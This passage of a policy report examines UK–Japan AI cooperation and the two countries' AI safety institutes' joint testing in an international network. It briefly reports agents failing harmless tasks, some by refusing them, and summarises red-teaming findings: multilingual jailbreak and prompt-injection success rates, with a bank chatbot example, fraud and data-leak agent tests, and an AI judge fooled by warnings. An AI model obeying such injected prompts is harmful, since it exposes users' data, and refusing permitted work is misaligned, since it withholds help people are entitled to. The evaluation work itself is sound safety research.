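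The most likely explanation is that UK–Japan business had moved to other channels. The two governments launched an annual-style meeting of foreign and economy ministers in March 2025, agreed partnerships on industrial strategy and economic security the same year, and upgraded their cyber partnership in January 2026. When the foreign ministers met in Tokyo in April 2026, they endorsed several of these in *Japan-UK Foreign Ministers’ Strategic Dialogue 2026* (2026), but mentioned neither AI nor the Digital Partnership. Senior officials may still meet as the Digital Group without publicity. Even so, the two governments seem not to have kept to the yearly ministerial meeting, one of the few commitments in the Partnership that an outsider could check.

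### The Frontier Technology Partnership

The two countries took up AI again, at a higher level, on 14 June 2026, when prime ministers Keir Starmer and Takaichi Sanae signed the *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* in London. It lists the 2022 Digital Partnership among the agreements it builds on and is also non-binding. AI comes first among the technologies it covers, ahead of quantum computing, space and nuclear power.

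The prime ministers wanted their countries to be "AI makers and not just AI takers". Most of the AI paragraph is about reaching that goal. They undertook to bring the two countries' AI industries closer together, to do joint research on using AI in science, to look for ways to combine their strengths in AI chips, and to make supply chains more resilient. They made four promises closer to governance:

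- to deepen cooperation between the two safety institutes on the science of evaluating AI
- to promote the Hiroshima AI Process further, and look for overlaps in their work on AI with developing countries
- to set up a "high-level dialogue on AI"
- to support Japan in hosting an AI summit after Switzerland's in 2027

The paragraph omits interoperability between AI rules, which the two governments had promised to work on in 2022 and again in each of the next three years. The prime ministers did promise elsewhere in the document to coordinate on international standards and regulation, and interoperability is one of the aims of the Hiroshima AI Process. But the emphasis had clearly moved from making rules compatible to building an industry. This fits wider British policy. In the January 2025 statement, the ministries singled out one British AI policy, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which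 aims to spread the use of AI across the country.

The dialogue is the main new mechanism, but the prime ministers did not set its membership, frequency or starting date. Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, spoke to Takaichi by phone on 20 August. The Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with Prime Minister Takaichi of Japan* (2026) lists trade, defence, Ukraine and the Indo-Pacific as the topics, but does not list AI.

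The first formal follow-up came on 9 October, when the two countries' science and technology committee, set up under a 1994 treaty, met in Tokyo. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), in *日英科学技術協力合同委が東京で13回目*, reported that ministers from both sides attended for the first time and that the committee will help carry out the Frontier Technology Partnership. AI was one of four priority fields out of fifteen. In Akinai's account, the plans for AI covered the safety institutes, Japan's summit and joint research on AI for science, but not the high-level dialogue. At a press conference on 4 November, Corin Robertson, Britain's next ambassador to Japan, called for closer cooperation on AI, but the Jiji news agency's report, *Next British Envoy to Japan Calls for Stronger Cooperation on AI* (2026), does not mention the dialogue either.

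There is therefore no public sign that it has begun. Six months is not a long delay, especially with a change of prime minister during that time. The two governments announced a dialogue on space in January 2026 and planned its first meeting for November, ten months later. However, the October plans included a month for the space meeting but none for this.

Britain and Japan have both pursued AI cooperation with other countries, so a dialogue between them, if it starts, will be one of several. On 13 October, Burnham's government renewed an agreement with Canada that covers information on the risks of advanced AI, coordinated evaluations, possible staff exchanges and technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). In late October, Takaichi and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed on a high-level AI dialogue, according to News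 On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*.

### Outside views of the Partnership

Few outsiders have commented on the Partnership's work on AI. An article in the June 2026 issue of AI Magazine judged that it had "mostly remained a channel" for sharing policy ideas and research. The article called for "practical alignment" through joint technical standards, coordinated safety-testing protocols, and certification of trustworthy AI systems that would work in both countries.

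Industry had asked for something similar eighteen months earlier. In *Building a Roadmap from the Hiroshima Accord to the Expo 2025*, JEITA and techUK praised the governments' progress but wanted a "practical roadmap" running to the 2025 world's fair in Osaka and beyond. They made seven proposals, starting with a clear programme of ministerial meetings and a defined role for companies in all four pillars of the Partnership. Another was a regular dialogue among regulators, companies, academics and civil society on harmonising rules and standards for technologies such as AI. Several of the proposals ask for contracts and research money that would benefit the associations' members. But the request for a programme of meetings looks reasonable now that the yearly Council appears to have lapsed.

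The governments' response was friendly but noncommittal. In the January 2025 statement, the ministries "highlighted" the associations' work but did not take up the roadmap. They said they had made "significant progress across the 4 pillars". They could also point to the Frontier Technology Partnership as a later and more ambitious answer. techUK welcomed that partnership as a meaningful deepening of the relationship, although the near-term opportunities it identified for British firms were in chip manufacturing, quantum computers and defence.

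The magazine's description is mostly accurate on AI. Its main omission is the safety institutes' joint testing, which went beyond sharing ideas. But the description is too harsh on the Partnership as a whole, as the work on the security of internet-connected devices shows. In January 2024 the ministries said they were working towards recognising each other's security schemes for products such as smart cameras. They signed a memorandum in November 2025, and mutual recognition began in January 2026, as Akinai reported. This gives manufacturers interoperability they can use, and the two governments have reported nothing similar for AI.

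## Joint work by the British and Japanese AI safety institutes

Britain and Japan each have an AI safety institute, a government body that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Tests involving both institutes are the most concrete AI work the two governments have reported.

### How the institutes began

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including Japan, the United States and China, issued a joint declaration there acknowledging that the most capable AI models could cause serious harm. At the summit, Rishi Sunak launched Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which built on a taskforce the government had set up earlier that year.

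The Japanese government announced its own institute that December. Ten ministries and five research and technical bodies founded it in February 2024, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)'s *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). In an overview of its history, J-AISI (2025) writes that its founding followed "the Hiroshima AI Process and the UK-hosted AI Safety Summit". It does not mention the Digital Partnership there or in either of its annual reports. Britain evidently influenced Japan's decision through the summit, which it held for 28 countries, rather than through the Partnership.

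The two institutes differ greatly in structure and size. UK AISI is part of DSIT, so one ministry makes the policy and employs the testers. It works with AI companies to evaluate frontier models, the most capable ones available. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) counted about 200 staff at UK AISI in March 2026. J-AISI itself had about 30, including part-timers, the same as in January 2025. Its secretariat is in a technology agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries now take part in its work, and a council led by the Cabinet Office passes the government's policy on to it. Many of its staff are on loan from ministries and companies, and its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of an insurance group.

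J-AISI mostly produces guidance and tools for other people's testing. It has published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In September 2025 it released a free evaluation tool with its source code. It also helps write international standards. More than 30 organisations have joined its working group on applying safety tests in fields such as robotics and healthcare.

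Because of these differences, each institute has something to offer the other. Britain has the staff and software to run large tests, while Japan can supply Japanese-language data, expert reviewers and links to the bodies that write standards. But J-AISI cannot yet give Britain much help with testing frontier models. In its March 2026 report, it still planned to "start building" the means to evaluate AI independently. It also complained that the organisations behind it follow different rules on handling information and that its layers of governance slow it down. Both problems would worry any partner thinking of sharing confidential results about an unreleased model.

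The gap may narrow, because in December 2025 the Japanese cabinet approved a plan to roughly double J-AISI's staff straight away. That would give it about 60 people, as many as J-AISI estimates the American institute and the EU's AI Office each have.

### The Network's pilot test

The institutes' joint testing takes place in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, building on a statement from the AI summit in Seoul that May, according to its *Mission Statement* (2024). The Japan AI Safety Institute describes the Network as an American initiative. It has published three joint testing exercises.

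| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and hacking, February 2025 | AI agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| British role | Ran tests alongside the other two leaders | Led and ran the hacking tests | Led the hacking tests and ran them with others |
| Japanese role | None named | Co-led the language tests and ran some in Japanese | Translated and reviewed; no recorded test runs |
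| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Unnamed |

For the pilot, the three leaders tested the same model on the same public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. On a set of school maths problems, the model at first scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in the American one. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how they had extracted the model's answers and the limits they had set on how much it could write while reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

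The three teams' scores differed more on a reading test. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, records 73.3 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions, so this time the gap was not due to a mistake. The result matters for interoperability, because a regulator in one country can hardly rely on a test from another if two competent institutes can differ by nine points on the same model.

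The Network presented the pilot as a proof of concept and was not trying to determine whether the model was safe. It acknowledged that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy for current models.

Japan's part in the pilot is unclear. The Network named only the three leaders and wrote that other members had given "input". In their January 2025 statement, published by the UK government, the ministers described both countries as participants. That may be true, but the Network's account does not show Japan doing any testing. At the San Francisco meeting, Japan and Singapore co-chaired a session on testing in several languages, which became the subject of the next exercise.

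### Testing across languages

In the first half of the second exercise, Singapore and Japan led a study of whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in nine languages besides English. Some were requests for help with violent crime, fraud, piracy or invading someone's privacy. Others were attempts to trick the model into breaking its instructions. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems. A third AI model then rated whether each answer was acceptable, and human reviewers checked the ratings.

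The safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that reviewers accepted an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The researchers, who come from the participating institutes, did not say which model was which. They warned that they had used only two models, one test run per language and few reviewers, and that some translated prompts did not suit the local culture.

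Britain led the other half, which tested whether a model's hacking skills change with the language of the instructions. Japan and South Korea translated the tasks, Britain ran the tests with its own open-source software, Inspect, and Japan compared results in Japanese and English. On the public record, this is the closest the British and Japanese institutes have come to a joint experiment. However, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) includes no figures from Japan's comparison, and its count of runs on the main hacking benchmark covers only English and Korean.

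### What Japan learned about Japanese

Japan's chapter of the full report shows what a country can gain by taking part. J-AISI's reviewers checked one model's answers to 400 Japanese prompts and compared their verdicts with the AI judge's:

| | Reviewers accepted the answer | Reviewers rejected the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge accepted it | 319 | 40 |
| AI judge rejected it | 0 | 41 |

The judge rated 41 answers, about 10 per cent, as unacceptable, while the reviewers rejected 81, about 20 per cent. The judge therefore missed about half of the unacceptable answers and made the model look safer than it was. With the second model, it missed 19 of the 30 unacceptable answers.

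Across all the languages, the judge most often went wrong when an answer opened with a warning and then helped. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

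J-AISI thought the judge showed promise as a screening tool, since the reviewers also rejected every answer it rejected. This seems generous, because staff who checked only the rejected answers would never see more than half of the bad answers from the two models together. The judge's verdicts may differ from the reviewers' own judgement even more than the results show, because the reviewers could see those verdicts as they worked and may have leaned towards agreeing with them.

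J-AISI could have found these errors by itself, but it could not have learned alone how Japanese compares with other languages. The judge and the reviewers disagreed on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers, the highest rate of the ten languages. This gives anyone who sells an AI product in Japan and relies on automated safety tests a specific reason to pay for human checks.

The Japanese team also measured prompt injection, in which part of a message is designed to make a model break its rules. For instance, a bank's chatbot might be told to discuss only the customer who is logged in, and a user might then ask for someone else's balance. Against one model, 63.7 per cent of these attacks succeeded when the prompts were in Japanese, compared with only 26.3 per cent in English. A developer who tested it only in English would have underestimated the risk to Japanese customers.

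### Testing AI agents

The third exercise dealt with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a web browser. All the members except the United States took part. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In one task, the agent had to post some tweets from a file, and one of the tweets in the file contained a password.

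*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two agents behaved safely in only 46 per cent and 23 per cent of tasks on average. These figures partly measure incompetence, because an agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or using its tools wrongly. Failures to carry out harmless tasks were common, at about 30 per cent in English. The AI judges were also less reliable than in the language exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent.

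The paper advised against reading much into small differences, since two percentage points amounted to about three tasks and each test was run only once. The tools were simulated, and agents sometimes noticed this. One agent asked to create a fake identity did so, but added that people should use such simulations responsibly.

Britain led the hacking tests again. UK AISI, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models 119 hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time to see which affected the results. Most of the settings made little difference. Doubling one model's text allowance barely improved its success rate, even though it had used up the original allowance on about 81 per cent of its failed attempts at the harder puzzles. This is useful for planning tests, since long runs are expensive.

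Japan's institute translated tasks, reviewed the Japanese answers and checked English ones in Singapore's half of the exercise. Seah and colleagues do not credit it with running or analysing the hacking tests. Britain and Japan therefore both took part but mostly worked on separate things.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares every member's documented role across the three exercises. Britain led part of each exercise and ran models in all three, while Japan did so only in the language exercise. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other members. Even so, Japan's recorded role shrank between February and July 2025, and its institute's staff of 30 is a plausible reason. Adan and colleagues had found no fourth exercise by October 2026.

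### The Network since December 2025

In San Diego in December 2025, members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This dropped the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from their own names. Britain became Network Coordinator, a role that the UK government says involves helping to shape the members' work on measuring AI. A few months earlier, J-AISI had listed the United States as the chair and Britain as the secretariat, so Britain was already doing much of the organising.

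The Network released a paper on areas of consensus and open questions in AI evaluation in February 2026, around the time of the AI summit in India. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, one point of agreement was that an evaluation should have a clear purpose. This bears on the pilot's reading test, because how hard testers should work to get the best out of a model depends on whether they want to know the most it can do or how it behaves in ordinary use.

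In the *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* that June, the two prime ministers promised deeper cooperation between the institutes "through" the Network. This is the most direct promise about the two institutes, but it relies on a group with eight other members, which had not published a joint test for almost a year.

### How much of this is bilateral?

UK AISI has closer arrangements with other institutes. It signed a memorandum with its American counterpart in 2024, and that November the two published results from parallel tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had run before its release. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the tests covered the model's biological, cyber and software abilities and its safeguards. In May 2026 Britain signed a memorandum with Australia. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving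 AI security risks* lists information sharing on what frontier models can do, research into new risks, common testing methods and possible staff exchanges.

J-AISI's memoranda are with companies. The first, with Anthropic, covers exchanging information on how companies can evaluate their models' abilities, limits and risks (Japan AI Safety Institute, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました*, 2025). The second, with OpenAI, is about exploring cooperation on safety evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity (Japan AI Safety Institute, *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました*, 2026). J-AISI's summaries don't mention testing models before release.

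There is no public sign of a memorandum between UK AISI and J-AISI. J-AISI's March 2026 report gave the Anthropic agreement its own entry but recorded no agreement with UK AISI. It did list Britain among eleven partners with which J-AISI had exchanged views. In June 2026 the prime ministers listed earlier UK–Japan agreements on cyber security, semiconductors and quantum technology, but none between the institutes. The institutes could have an unpublished arrangement, but that would be odd, since both have publicised their agreements with others.

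J-AISI's inexperience does not fully explain the gap, because Britain signed an agreement with Australia nine months after J-AISI's August 2025 overview of the Network gave no founding date for an Australian institute. J-AISI's difficulties with sharing information may be a better explanation, or the two sides may have found the Network sufficient.

Japan has also done more with the United States than with Britain to make AI rules compatible. In April and September 2024, J-AISI published comparisons of the terms and concepts in Japan's AI guidelines for business and the main American framework for managing AI risks. A company that follows one of these documents can use the comparisons to see how much of the other it already covers. The comparisons are a practical step towards the interoperability that Britain and Japan promised each other in 2022, but J-AISI's reports include no similar comparison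 with British guidance.

The ministers' phrase "strong and enduring relationship" looks inflated, and "friendly and regular" would have been more accurate. Murakami appeared on a panel with the heads of the British and American institutes at Stanford in April 2024, and J-AISI held talks with several governments, including Britain's, in Seoul the following month. But J-AISI's first annual report records only 14 exchanges of views, lectures and training sessions with all its foreign partners combined.

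### Did the Partnership bring the institutes together?

The best argument that the Partnership contributed to the institutes' joint work is that the same ministries are involved in both. DSIT, which inherited the Partnership on the British side, contains UK AISI. All three Japanese signatories take part in J-AISI, and two of them oversee the agency that houses it. Officials preparing for a Digital Council would naturally have asked the institutes what they were doing together. In January 2025, ministers discussed further work on testing. Three weeks later, the Network presented an exercise in which Britain and Japan had each led a part.

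But the timing does not support a causal link. Japan and Singapore had been chairing the Network's discussion of multilingual testing since November, and members could hardly have translated and reviewed thousands of prompts in three weeks. In addition, Japan's main partner in that work was Singapore, not Britain.

The institutes would very probably have met and tested models together without the Partnership. Both governments set up their institutes after Bletchley and joined a Network that the United States had started. The Partnership may have helped in ways that are not on the public record, such as by introducing officials or giving them a reason to follow up after a meeting. But if it had been the main reason for the cooperation, the two institutes would probably have had a project of their own, and neither government has announced one.
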